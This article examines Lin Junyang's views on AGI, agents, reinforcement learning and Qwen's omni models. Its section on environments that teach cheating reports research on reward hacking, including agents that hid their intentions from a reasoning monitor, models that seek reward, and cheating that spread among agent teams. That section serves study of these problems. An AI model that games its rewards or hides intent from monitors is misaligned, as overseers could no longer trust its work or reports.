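# Lin Junyang on the path to AGI: agents, omni models and multimodality

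## What does Lin Junyang mean by AGI, and how does he propose to reach it?

Lin Junyang, also known as Junyang Lin and Justin Lin, is a Chinese researcher in artificial intelligence (AI). Until March 2026 he was technical lead of Qwen, a family of AI models that the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba builds and largely makes available for anyone to download. He now runs Pragmatik Labs, a start-up in Shanghai. He thinks chatbots, including those that reason at length before answering, should give way to systems that act. Such a system would use a computer, and later a robot body, check the results of its actions, and keep going until it finished a long job. He describes this as the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition that usually means AI able to match people at most kinds of mental work. His proposed path is fairly clear, but what he means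 by AGI is less so, because he has described it in several ways that do not quite agree.

### From linguistics to Pragmatik Labs

Lin has a bachelor's degree in English literature and a master's in linguistics from Peking University, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*, and in 2019 he joined Alibaba's research arm, the DAMO Academy, where he worked on text generation for the shopping site Taobao. One early system, KOBE, used a product's attributes, information about the audience and outside knowledge to generate descriptions for particular kinds of shopper, according to AI Engineer's *Junyang Lin*, a conference organiser's speaker profile. He then worked on M6 and OFA, two projects that combined text with images, and became one of Qwen's technical leads at the end of 2022, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *林俊旸官宣Pragmatik Labs* (2026). This history helps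 to explain why vision and speech recur in his account of AGI, because he was working on them before Qwen existed.

Lin left Alibaba on 4 March 2026 and worked for some months afterwards as an independent researcher. On his personal website, he described the question behind his work roughly as how to get from models that produce convincing outputs to systems that reason, act and improve by interacting with the world.

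Pragmatik Labs, which he announced on 11 August, is his attempt at an answer. Its website lists digital agents for knowledge work and industrial workflows, physical agents that operate in real surroundings, frontier research, and products. Lin had already set up a robotics team inside Qwen, which he disclosed in October 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's launch report, *林俊旸官宣AI创企语用科技！腾讯投了，做Agent* (2026).

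The lab has raised money quickly. Gaorong Ventures and HSG (formerly Sequoia China) led the first round, joined by Tencent and a fund that the Shanghai government finances entirely. TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief's Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in November of a second, smaller round, with the carmaker Geely among the new investors. The $5 billion valuation was two and a half times the August figure. The Next Web found no model, product or demonstration at the launch, and there was no sign of a release by early December 2026. So far the lab shows what Lin believes and what investors will pay for his record, but it has produced no evidence about whether he is right.

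### A model that tidies a desktop

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, an algorithm runs an enormous body of writing through the model and adjusts its parameters (internal numbers) until the model is good at predicting each next token (a word or part of one). Further training turns it into a model that follows instructions, which is roughly what a chatbot is.

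In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards whatever scored well. This requires a way to score the results, but nobody has to write out a worked solution. Lin gave an example in a June 2025 talk at a developers' conference, which appears with its transcript in AI Engineer's *The Future of Qwen*. During RL, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters went from about 65 to 80 on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils.

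Even with all of this, the model can only write text. If asked how to tidy a cluttered computer desktop, it gives advice. In the same talk, Lin showed a Qwen3 model that had access to the file system and tidied the desktop itself. The model first reasons about which tool it needs, a tool being a function such as "list the files in this folder" or "move this file", and then calls it. The result comes back as more text, which the model uses to reason about and choose the next call. This loop repeats until the files are in order, and then the model reports to the user that it has finished.

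Lin called this a very simple example, but it contains most of what he means by an agent: a system that plans, acts through tools, observes the results and revises its plan until a task is done. The model cannot decide where a file belongs before it has seen what is on the desktop. If a move fails because the destination folder does not exist, it has to detect the failure and create the folder. Reasoning beforehand cannot supply this information. It has to come from the environment, meaning whatever the agent acts on and gets feedback from. Here the environment is a file system, but it could also be a web browser or a room. Lin defines "interaction" broadly. At AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, he said that even opening a folder to look inside counts, according to the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

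A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, image, video or audio. The desktop example needs only text, because a file system returns names and messages. An agent that had to drag icons with a mouse pointer would also need images of the screen.

### What he has said AGI is

Lin's remarks about AGI are scattered, and most were made in passing. The oldest idea is a diagram of a system he and his colleagues designed in 2022, with a "brain" in the middle. He recalled it in his AGI-Next talk, the fuller English text of which is Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026). They did not know what the brain would be, but they thought every modality and task should go into it and come out again. Lin said this was the real vision of AGI.

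This is an odd description of AGI because it covers a system's layout but not its ability. A small, unintelligent model could take in text, pictures and sound through one central network and output all three. Lin presumably assumes that the central network would also be intelligent, but the diagram doesn't show this, or any reason why a very capable system with separate parts for sight and speech wouldn't count as AGI.

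His second description of AGI is entirely about ability. During the panel at the same summit, the moderator asked whether start-ups or the big model companies would build general-purpose agents. Lin avoided giving start-ups advice and instead talked about the long tail, a term he took from his earlier work on recommendation systems, where a few popular items get nearly all the attention and a huge number of obscure ones get almost none. Requests to an AI are distributed similarly, and he considers the common ones easy. In his view, the value lies in solving a peculiar problem for a user who has searched everywhere and found nobody who could help. "What people now call AGI is really about solving this problem," he said in ChinaTalk's translation.

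A story from his talk that day illustrates the idea, though he told it to explain why Qwen supports 119 languages and dialects. Friends in Pakistan kept pressing him to add Urdu because they had no large model they could use. For them, Urdu support was worth far more than another point on an English test. Serving the long tail can require only modest generality, since Lin's team dealt with such gaps by collecting data for particular languages once someone had noticed the need. The agent in his panel remark would be much harder to build because it would have to cope with a problem that nobody had noticed.

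It is also hard to measure. If a researcher gathers a few hundred rare problems into a test, developers can start training on similar ones, and the problems are then no longer rare for the model. When no human can help with a problem, it may also be unclear who can check the answer. Some answers can be tested directly, by seeing whether a program runs or a machine starts, but many obscure questions in law or medicine can't be checked so quickly.

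In Wallstreetcn's text, Lin also said that he cared little whether a Qwen model became the strongest mathematical brain, and more whether it could contribute to society as a real person does. He did not mention AGI here, so this is better read as an aim for his own models than as a definition. But it implies that a system that could only prove hard theorems would disappoint him.

Lin's latest remark on AGI came in August 2026, when he explained his company's name on X. He wrote that he had studied linguistics because a friend recommended pragmatics, the study of meaning in context, and that the name also stood for "pragmaticism which we believe agi should targets on". He did not elaborate. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined "pragmaticism" in 1905 for his own version of pragmatism, which holds that the meaning of an idea lies in its conceivable practical effects. This is a theory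 of meaning and doesn't provide a way to evaluate an AI system. The Next Web interpreted Lin more loosely, as saying that a system should be judged by how well it works in the world and not by its score on a benchmark (a standard test). That fits the rest of what he has said, but it is the reporter's interpretation.

Lin still sees value in benchmarks. At AGI-Next he was pleased with Qwen's scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects, and he wanted more tests that resembled real work. He also wondered whether evaluation might become dynamic, and mentioned an experiment in which AI models traded stocks, though he admitted that the results involved a lot of luck. That is about as close as he has come to proposing a test of real-world usefulness, but trading gains that depend so much on luck would be weak evidence of AGI.

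In all of these descriptions AGI is broad, and in all but the 2022 diagram its breadth matters because it is useful to somebody. They differ on what an observer should look at, which is the inside of the machine in the diagram and the individual problems it solves in the long-tail remark. Contributing to society is a vaguer criterion, since people contribute in ways that have little to do with solving problems, such as being reliable or taking responsibility for a decision. None of the descriptions includes a list of tasks, a threshold or a procedure for settling disputes, so two people who accepted everything Lin has said could examine the same system and disagree about whether it was AGI.

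### Why "agent" replaced "model"

Lin titled his AGI-Next talk "Towards a Generalist Agent" and told the audience why he had changed it from "Towards a Generalist Model". Wallstreetcn's English version is muddled here. In it, Lin first complains that "model" is too broad a term, then prefers "agent" as the larger concept. His explanation supports the second statement. An agent uses tools on its own, as people do, while a model that only returns an answer leaves someone else to use it. Lin regards this ability to use tools as a large part of what separates people from animals.

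He also had a more technical reason. In the older way of training, people labelled data with the output a model should produce for each input. With RL, he argued, a team that can get a model to reason and can evaluate the outcome may apply the same method to almost anything. He said this was partly why someone from language models now dared to work on robots. But evaluating the outcome is easy when the task is a sum or a program with tests, and much harder when the task is to write a good report. Lin knew this from experience, and told the developers' conference in June 2025 that RL for Qwen's research-report tool was really hard to do.

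The new title reflected a view Lin already held. In that June talk he spoke of a generalist model and a generalist agent together, and he ended by saying that the field was moving "from the era of training models to training agents".

### The roadmap of June 2025

That sentence summed up a four-part plan, which Lin introduced as what his team still had to do "to achieve AGI". He next described the goal as a really good foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which people build other things) and foundation agent. He seems to have seen this goal and AGI as much the same.

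Lin believed that more pretraining could still improve models a lot, though he thought most people disagreed. His team had good data that it had not used or had not cleaned properly. It could also add images and synthetic (machine-generated) data, and might one day use reinforcement learning (RL) during pretraining.

**More computing power for RL.** Developers had scaled up model size and the amount of pretraining data. Lin now wanted to scale up RL on long tasks in which the model gets feedback from an environment, as in the desktop example but over many more steps.

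Lin wanted models to handle a context of one million tokens well, then ten million, and eventually to have no limit. A model's context window is the amount of text or other input, measured in tokens, that it can use at once. An agent that works for hours fills this window with its own reasoning and tool results.

**More modalities.** Qwen models should take in and produce more kinds of material, and a single model should both understand images and generate them.

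Lin set a figure and a date only for context length, which was to reach at least a million tokens for most Qwen models within 2025. According to AI Engineer's notes on the talk, Qwen3 models offered 32,000 or 128,000 tokens at their release that spring. In January 2026 Lin said that Qwen had passed a million and had reached several million internally, though he thought even this might not be enough. The other parts of his proposal give a direction but no target. His loose definitions do less harm than they might, because people can judge progress in each direction without agreeing on what AGI is.

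The definitions matter more for the fourth part of the plan, adding modalities. Lin conceded in the talk that this may not make a model any more intelligent, but said it makes the model more capable and productive. His example was an agent that operates a computer through its screen, which he considered almost impossible to build without vision. If AGI means the greatest possible reasoning ability, then by his account adding modalities might contribute nothing to it. It belongs in the plan only if AGI is defined by how much useful work a system can do.

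## Why does he think models must learn by acting, not only by thinking longer?

Lin made this argument most fully in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, an essay of 26 March 2026, three weeks after he left Alibaba. He says the field learned how to do RL on language models through its work on longer reasoning, and he wants to apply the method to tasks in which the model has to act.

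### Rewards that a program can check

A reasoning model writes out long intermediate text before it answers. OpenAI introduced the public to the idea with o1 in 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek followed with R1, which showed that others could reproduce it. Lin concludes from both that reinforcement learning needs feedback that is deterministic, stable and abundant. Mathematics and programming provide it, because software can compare a final answer with the known one or run tests on code. Human ratings are a weaker signal, since people may reward an answer that merely looks right.

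The workings of a common RL algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), make the point clearer. As a technical blog post with a similar title, *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*, explains, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and the algorithm gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

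Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 16 of 64 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 64 fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces it as strongly as a right one.

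QwQ-32B, the Qwen model that improved at AIME during RL, belongs to this phase. So does Qwen3's "thinking budget", a cap on how many tokens the model may use for reasoning. In his June 2025 talk, Lin said Qwen3 scored just over 40 on AIME 2024 with a very small budget and above 80 with 32,000 tokens. The gains were smaller on visual mathematics. According to AI Engineer's write-up, QVQ, a Qwen model that reasons about images, scored 43.5% on the MathVision test with 4,000 tokens and 48.1% with 24,000. These scores are now dated, but they show that thinking longer helped, sometimes by a large margin.

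One limit is the supply of problems that software can mark. At the January 2026 summit Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese model developer Zhipu, warned that such problems were gradually running out, according to Wallstreetcn. People still have to judge whether a web page looks good, for instance. Moving from reasoning to agents doesn't remove this limit, and long tasks may make it worse.

### Qwen3's two modes

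In early 2025 Lin and many of his colleagues wanted one model that could either answer at once or think first, and that would ideally adjust the amount of thinking to the request. They tried to achieve this with Qwen3. The team first trained it on long worked reasoning, then applied RL to reasoning problems. In a third stage, called "thinking mode fusion", they combined this reasoning with direct answering, and they finished with general RL.

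Lin now thinks the hard part was the data. A business that uses a model to label support tickets wants short, fast, cheap answers in a fixed format, so the model has to be trained on data that makes it brief. For difficult problems, it needs data that trains it to spend tokens and explore alternatives. If a team mixes the two kinds of data carelessly, Lin writes, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, while the direct answers become less reliable and cost more. He admits that his team "did not get everything right". Later in 2025, Qwen went back to separate Instruct and Thinking models in its 2507 releases, at both 30 billion and 235 billion parameters.

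He also gives a commercial reason for the split. Many customers still wanted cheap, fast, direct answers for batch work, which would justify selling a separate model even if the merger had worked perfectly. Other developers did merge the modes. By Lin's account, Anthropic offered ordinary and extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it regarded reasoning as part of a model's general ability, and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's V3.1 were hybrids too. So the conflict in the data was probably a problem of execution rather than an unavoidable result of merging. Lin offers no measurements showing how much of Qwen3's trouble came from merging itself.

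Lin still wants a merged model, one that chooses its own level of effort from a smooth range, but he dislikes hybrids that behave like two personalities stitched together. Anthropic influenced his view of what thinking is for. Claude 4 could call tools while reasoning, and Anthropic emphasised coding and long-running work. Lin argues that a very long reasoning trace may mean that a model is failing to prioritise or to act when it should.

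### Thinking in order to act

This is the idea behind "agentic thinking", Lin's term for thinking in order to act, with plans that the model keeps updating from the environment's feedback. He lists five abilities that it needs and that a pure reasoning model can mostly do without. For example, a coding agent repairing a shop's checkout page that shows the wrong totals must at some point stop reading the code and change something. It has to choose among tools such as a search, a test run or the error log, and which to use first. It has to work with partial and noisy feedback, since a test can fail for a reason unrelated to the totals. When the first repair doesn't work, it has to revise its plan. It must also keep track of the task and what it has tried, even after forty tool calls.

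Although a model could read about all this in pretraining, Lin's case for practice is that RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces and that earns a reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) supports him, provided that the behaviour succeeds often enough in training. The researchers trained language models on games in which a key usually works but the agent sometimes does better to switch to a hammer. When training included enough successful switches, RL closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy on new problems. The models switched more often where it paid and less often where it didn't. But when the switch was rare in training, RL kept reinforcing the key and cut the original model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

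So an agent can become worse at revising its plan after long practice if the plan nearly always works during that practice. Tang described a similar problem at Zhipu, where agents with too little data got stuck in narrow habits during RL. His team periodically went back to training on worked examples to restore variety. He also said that AutoGLM, Zhipu's 9-billion-parameter agent for operating phones, improved at agent tasks but might lose some of its general language and reasoning ability. Lin's essay doesn't discuss this trade-off.

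Lin expects agentic thinking to become the dominant kind and to replace much of the older "static monologue". Even on a very hard mathematics problem, he writes, an advanced system should be able to search, run code and check its work. That seems right, since running a calculation is more reliable than imagining its result. But this argument for adding tools to reasoning doesn't show that longer reasoning has stopped helping. When a problem's statement contains everything the model needs, it may be hard to separate the effect of using tools from the effect of reasoning for longer.

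### Why the hardware sits idle

In RL for reasoning, the model writes an answer and a checker scores it. The attempts are independent, so the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model can generate text almost without a pause. In RL for agents, each rollout (one complete attempt at a task) switches between the model and its tools. The model sits inside a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a place to run code. Lin argues that the environment, which used to only score the finished answer, is now part of the training system, so a slow environment slows training.

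Suppose a coding agent repairs a program in ten rounds. In each round, the GPU takes 5 seconds to write a change, and then the tests run for 20 seconds on ordinary processors. One rollout takes 250 seconds, but the GPU is in use for only 50 of them. If the GPU serves four other rollouts during each test run, it stays busy the whole time.

| Invented example | GPU waits for the tests | GPU serves five rollouts in turn |
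|---|---|---|
| Time for one rollout | 250 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Share of time the GPU is busy | 20% | 100% |
| Rollouts per GPU per hour | 14.4 | 72 |

No single rollout gets any faster, but the same GPU finishes five times as many.

Separating training from inference (running the model to produce rollouts) also allows more frequent updates. Suppose 100 such GPUs run 500 rollouts at once, which take 250 seconds on average and 600 at the slowest. A separate group of GPUs needs 150 seconds to update the model from 500 finished rollouts. If the two groups take turns, each update has to wait for the slowest rollout and the next batch has to wait for the update, so a cycle takes 750 seconds. If they work independently, each finished rollout goes into a queue and a new one starts in its place. About 500 then arrive every 250 seconds, so the model gets three times as many updates. However,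 some rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which the training algorithm has to tolerate.

Zhipu had the same problem as Qwen. Tang told the January summit that Zhipu had built a fully asynchronous RL framework because its tasks differed so much in length. But better scheduling doesn't solve credit assignment. An agent may take 50 actions and receive one reward at the end, and standard GRPO doesn't distinguish the action that solved the task from a mistake the agent later repaired.

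Lin wants developers to care about the quality of environments as they once cared about the diversity of training data. His criteria include stability, realism, coverage, rich feedback and resistance to exploits. *RLAnything* (2026) offers some evidence that this helps. In its experiments on computer tasks and simulated household tasks, the environment and the model that assigns rewards adapted during training along with the agent. Each added adaptive part improved the agent's training, and the agent also did substantially better on unfamiliar kinds of task. A more striking result comes from InSTA, a 2025 project described in *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*. After training on tasks from 150,000 real websites, an agent with 1.7 billion parameters beat models with 235 billion at web navigation. Lin's argument predicts this kind of result, though this one covers only one kind of task.

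### Environments that teach cheating

Lin considers reward hacking the hardest problem in training such agents. Reward hacking means earning the reward by a shortcut that does not accomplish the intended task. A model that can search the web may look up the answers to its training problems. A coding agent may use information from later in a project's history, such as a version that already contains the fix, or misuse the logs. The scores rise, and the developers believe they have a superhuman agent when they have trained it to cheat. Better tools make the problem worse because they offer more shortcuts.

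Punishing a model for suspicious reasoning can backfire. *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking* describes a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues found that a second model could catch a coding agent cheating by reading its reasoning. When they made the monitor's judgment part of the reward, the agent learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

Lin's remedies are better environments, sturdier evaluators and protocols against cheating. These may do little about reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and does that. It might solve a problem honestly only because it expects a grader to catch a faked test result. It therefore looks perfectly behaved in a well-built environment. The danger is that it will act differently when it expects the grader to be absent or easy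 to fool.

The variety Lin wants in environments may also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If 1,000 rewarded attempts all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there could earn all 1,000 rewards. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can earn only ten, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards could still earn 1,000.

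The same logic appears in evolutionary biology, where the Price equation relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to RL, with reward in place of reproductive success. It trains a small artificial policy with GRPO and tracks a trait that the reward function ignores. The trait spread when it accompanied high-quality actions, declined when it accompanied poor ones, and could not spread if no action showed it. This fits *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still take over if the training is diverse enough.

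The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2026 that RL can increase reward-seeking over the course of training. They took versions of a model from several stages of RL, used synthetic documents to teach each one what its grader and another authority, such as its users, liked, and then tested which of the two it tried to please. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. This is only one replication on one model, but it suggests that RL with checkable rewards needn't produce reward-seekers. I think Lin's programme still needs variety, as the key-and-hammer games showed, but can't also rely on it as a safeguard.

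Cheating can also spread after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed, and was told not to use special tricks to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

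An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, but largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the study doesn't test Lin's claim about training, but it does suggest that his concern about evaluators should extend to agents in use, especially if they work in teams.

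### Is the model the product, or the team around it?

Lin expects agents to work in teams. In the March essay he describes an orchestrator that plans and hands out work, specialists with expertise in a field, and sub-agents for narrower tasks. He writes that "core intelligence" will increasingly come from how developers organise them. In January he had emphasised the model itself. "The model is the agent, and the agent is the product," he told the AGI-Next panel, in ChinaTalk's translation. He thought developers could achieve this by making the model more capable, for example through scaling.

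A good argument supports the January position. An agent that gets a vague instruction and works alone for hours has to make most of its decisions itself, and no harness can make them for a weak model. Lin pointed out that a model company that finds a fault can retrain the model or spend more computing power on it, which a company that builds on somebody else's model usually can't. Elaborate harnesses also have drawbacks. *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking* reports that Claude reached between 72% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. The post cites Anthropic's advice to keep harnesses minimal.

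The most convincing reason for the March position is that a single agent clutters its own context with search results and test output. A sub-agent can read fifty files and return one paragraph, leaving the lead agent free to track the plan. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who sat on the January panel with Lin, made a related argument about companies. He said that, for business customers, building a strong model and applying it took rather different skills, and that using a strong model well still took a lot of work on the application and its environment.

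Lin can hold both positions if the developer trains the model and the harness together. He seems to favor this in the March essay, where he describes the agent and its harness as the thing to train. But his emphasis has changed. If scaling the model were enough, harness engineering would be a temporary nuisance, yet in March he lists it among the main sources of competitive advantage.

We can't decide between them from the SWE-bench figures, which show that a model can score high with a simple harness but not what a richer harness would have added to the same model. To find out, someone would have to run one model in several harnesses and several models in one harness, on the same tasks and with the same computing budget. Vaid's experiments come closest to testing one model in several harnesses, though they measure honesty rather than skill. With the weights fixed, 30 of 68 single agents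 cheated when they were told that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this.

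## Does he think AGI needs vision, speech and a single omni model?

An agent can tidy files or repair code mostly through text, so Lin's argument for agents doesn't by itself justify building a model that sees or hears. He still wants one, but his two claims about why are not obviously consistent.

At the January 2026 summit he said that anything intelligent should naturally be multimodal, according to Wallstreetcn's rough translation. But he immediately added that scholars disagree about whether multimodality drives intelligence. In June 2025 he had said that more modalities might make a model more productive without making it more intelligent.

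The claims are compatible if the January one is about what an intelligent system would have rather than what makes it intelligent. People who lose their sight don't become less intelligent, though some jobs become much harder for them. Lin's explanation in January fits this reading, since he said that eyes and ears let people do more and asked whether a model with both could help people more. He has expressed hope for the stronger claim, that a model must see to think well, but hasn't argued for it. His 2022 "brain" diagram makes AGI multimodal by definition, which doesn't establish that claim either.

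### Eyes for a computer agent

His practical reason for wanting vision is still so that agents can use computers through the screen. "Without eyes it can't see, so we worked on this with no hesitation," he said in ChinaTalk's translation. Many programs offer only buttons and menus, so the agent has to take a screenshot, choose where to click, and take another screenshot to see what happened.

Tang Jie of Zhipu called this a detour at the same summit. Ideally, an AI would call an API, an interface through which one program gives commands to another, instead of pressing buttons designed for people. But phones and computers don't offer an API for everything, so Zhipu trained its agents to use both. Lin agreed, and his "truly perfect digital agent" would also combine the two. The need for vision therefore comes partly from the limits of today's software, and could shrink if developers added more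 APIs for agents.

Qwen's vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text and answer in text, began with Qwen-VL in 2023. Qwen2-VL followed, and then Qwen2.5-VL in January 2025. In these models, a separate network called a vision encoder turns the image into tokens that the language model processes alongside words. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which describes a later model with the same encoder, the encoder cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges each block of four into one token. Each token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, and a screenshot of 1,120 by 840 pixels would take 1,200 tokens. A forty-step task with a new screenshot at each step would take 48,000 tokens for the screenshots, which helps to explain why Lin wants longer context windows as well as vision.

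To press a button, an agent has to recognise it and output its position. The team reports in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) that its largest model led the field at locating items on desktop and phone screens. Lin mentioned phone and computer control first when he listed what had improved. He also wanted people to be able to sketch an app and have the model write the code, since many users find it hard to describe what they want in words.

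Lin was franker than most developers about how poorly models judge direction. They could pick out finer detail than Lin, who is short-sighted and has astigmatism, but they still got front, back, left and right wrong. He has no trouble telling left from right. His team spent a long time testing whether models could tell which way a living subject was facing. A computer agent with this fault might read the smallest label on the screen but click the wrong one of two identical buttons.

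Lin also wanted to add vision without making the model "dumber", which he said often happened. He didn't expect vision to raise the model's IQ much. He thought Qwen3-VL had finally avoided the loss and roughly matched the team's 235-billion-parameter language model. The technical report supports him, since Qwen3-VL's text results are comparable to that model's or better. But the language model was the team's previous flagship by then, so newer training may have made up for any loss from adding vision.

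### One spoken question, from camera to loudspeaker

An omni model takes in text, images, video and audio, and produces output in more than one modality. Qwen2.5-Omni, from March 2025, is built around a 7-billion-parameter language model and answers in text and speech. Its two main parts are the Thinker, which processes all the inputs and writes text, and the Talker, which produces the speech. The team separated them so that training for one kind of output wouldn't disrupt the other.

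Suppose someone films a shaking washing machine for six seconds and asks aloud whether the knocking comes from the drum or the hose. The vision encoder turns the frames into tokens, and an audio encoder turns the soundtrack into 150 tokens, one for every 40 milliseconds. The audio tokens cover both the question and the knocking, which a program that only transcribed speech would lose.

The Thinker has to match sounds with pictures, so each token carries a position in time, which increases by one every 40 milliseconds. A knock 3.2 seconds into the clip gets position 80, and so does a frame from the same moment. The system also splits the clip into two-second chunks, each with the pictures before the sound. The Thinker can then connect the knock with a frame of the drum hitting the casing, and it begins to write that the drum is the cause.

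The Talker receives the Thinker's internal states along with the words. The states carry information about the content and tone of the answer before the sentence is complete, which helps the Talker choose an intonation. But they group words by meaning rather than sound, so two words with similar meanings can have almost the same states even if they sound quite different. The Talker therefore needs the actual words to pronounce the right one.

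Finally, the Talker produces speech tokens, and a decoder turns them into sound one block at a time. For each block, the decoder uses only two earlier blocks and one later one. This allows streaming, so the user can hear the beginning of the answer while the Thinker is still writing the end. The encoders also process incoming sound and video in blocks.

Later versions changed several of these parts. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Jin Xu, Zhifang Guo, Hangrui Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Talker that no longer receives the Thinker's internal representations of text. It gets the text itself, along with sound and image features, so a safety filter or search tool can change the answer before the Talker speaks it. The report gives a theoretical delay of 234 milliseconds before the first sound of the reply to a spoken question.

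Qwen3.5-Omni uses one audio token for every 160 milliseconds of sound, according to *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which appeared in April, the month after Lin left. Ten hours of sound takes 225,000 tokens, which fits in the model's 256,000-token window. The same window holds only about 400 seconds of high-definition video at one frame per second, so an agent that watches a screen would run out of space long before one that listens.

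Its successor gets around this by watching selectively. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (September 2026) reports that the model can skim a long video, select the parts relevant to the question, and call tools to fetch those parts in more detail. It can also hand parts of the job to sub-agents. This approach is close to Lin's agentic thinking, applied to perception.

### What the extra modalities cost

In June 2025 Lin said he was a little surprised that Qwen2.5-Omni could beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a specialist model of the same size, at vision-language tasks. The published scores are closer to a tie. Omni scored 59.2 to VL's 58.6 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, and 67.9 to VL's 68.2 on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics.

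Its language ability suffered more. Omni scored below the text-only Qwen2.5-7B on all ten text tests the team reported. It scored 47.0 against 56.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 78.7 against 84.8 on the programming test HumanEval. Lin admitted the drop in his talk, "especially" in agent tasks, and expected better data and training methods to reverse it. The result was awkward for him because he wanted more modalities largely to improve agents.

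Six months after the first Omni report, the Qwen3-Omni team announced a model without any degradation compared with single-modality models. But according to Wallstreetcn, Lin, whom the Qwen3-Omni report lists as a core contributor, told the summit in January 2026 that Omni's intelligence had slipped slightly. Evidence supports both statements, but at different stages of training.

The team's best evidence is a controlled experiment on base models, which have only been pretrained. The team trained a text model, a vision-language model and an omni model of the same size, with the same text and image data and matched computing power. The omni model scored 81.69 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, against 81.24 for the text model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 60.42 against 60.84. Some scores rose and others fell, with no general loss.

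The finished reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni, however, scored lower than the text-only Qwen3 model of the same size. It scored 73.7 against 85.0 on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, and 63.2 against 72.4 on BFCL-v3, which tests whether a model calls tools correctly. The versions that answer directly were closer overall, with Omni scoring higher on AIME, 65.0 to 61.3, but much lower on logic puzzles. The Omni and text-only models went through different further training, so these gaps can't show that adding hearing and sight caused the lower scores. Still, the released reasoning model was weaker at agent work than its text-only counterpart, so Lin's description was the more accurate one for people who used it.

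The gap between the omni model's scores and those of its closest sibling narrowed after he left. Each pair in the table lists the omni model's score first. The coding and agent tests change from row to row, so only the difference within each pair means much.

| Omni model and its sibling | Science questions (GPQA) | Coding | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8 v 36.4 | 24.6 v 28.7 | not reported |
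| Qwen3-Omni-30B and Qwen3-30B, reasoning versions | 73.1 v 73.4 | 80.6 v 81.3 | 63.2 v 72.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Qwen3.5-Plus | 83.9 v 85.9 | 65.6 v 67.1 | 63.3 v 66.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.0 v 91.7 | 92.6 v 91.9 | 75.3 v 73.9 |

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored below Qwen3.5-Plus on 12 of 14 text tests, but usually by less than three points. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored above Qwen3.8-Flash on six of nine. The Qwen3.5-Omni team calls Qwen3.5-Plus a text-only counterpart, which is misleading, because the same report gives that model's scores on image tests. Qwen3.8-Flash handles images too. The last two rows therefore mostly show the effect of adding audio, and we can't use them to measure the effect of adding vision in either family.

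Part of the improvement probably comes from how the team now combines skills. It trains separate models for areas such as coding, agent tasks, vision and audio, and then trains one model on their outputs. For Qwen3.5-Omni it added a step for spoken questions, which the model had answered worse than typed ones. The team had the model answer the typed version of a question, then trained it to give that better answer when the question was spoken. Lin had predicted that better data and training would recover the loss, and for audio at least, he seems to have been right.

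### How much of the intelligence is in the language?

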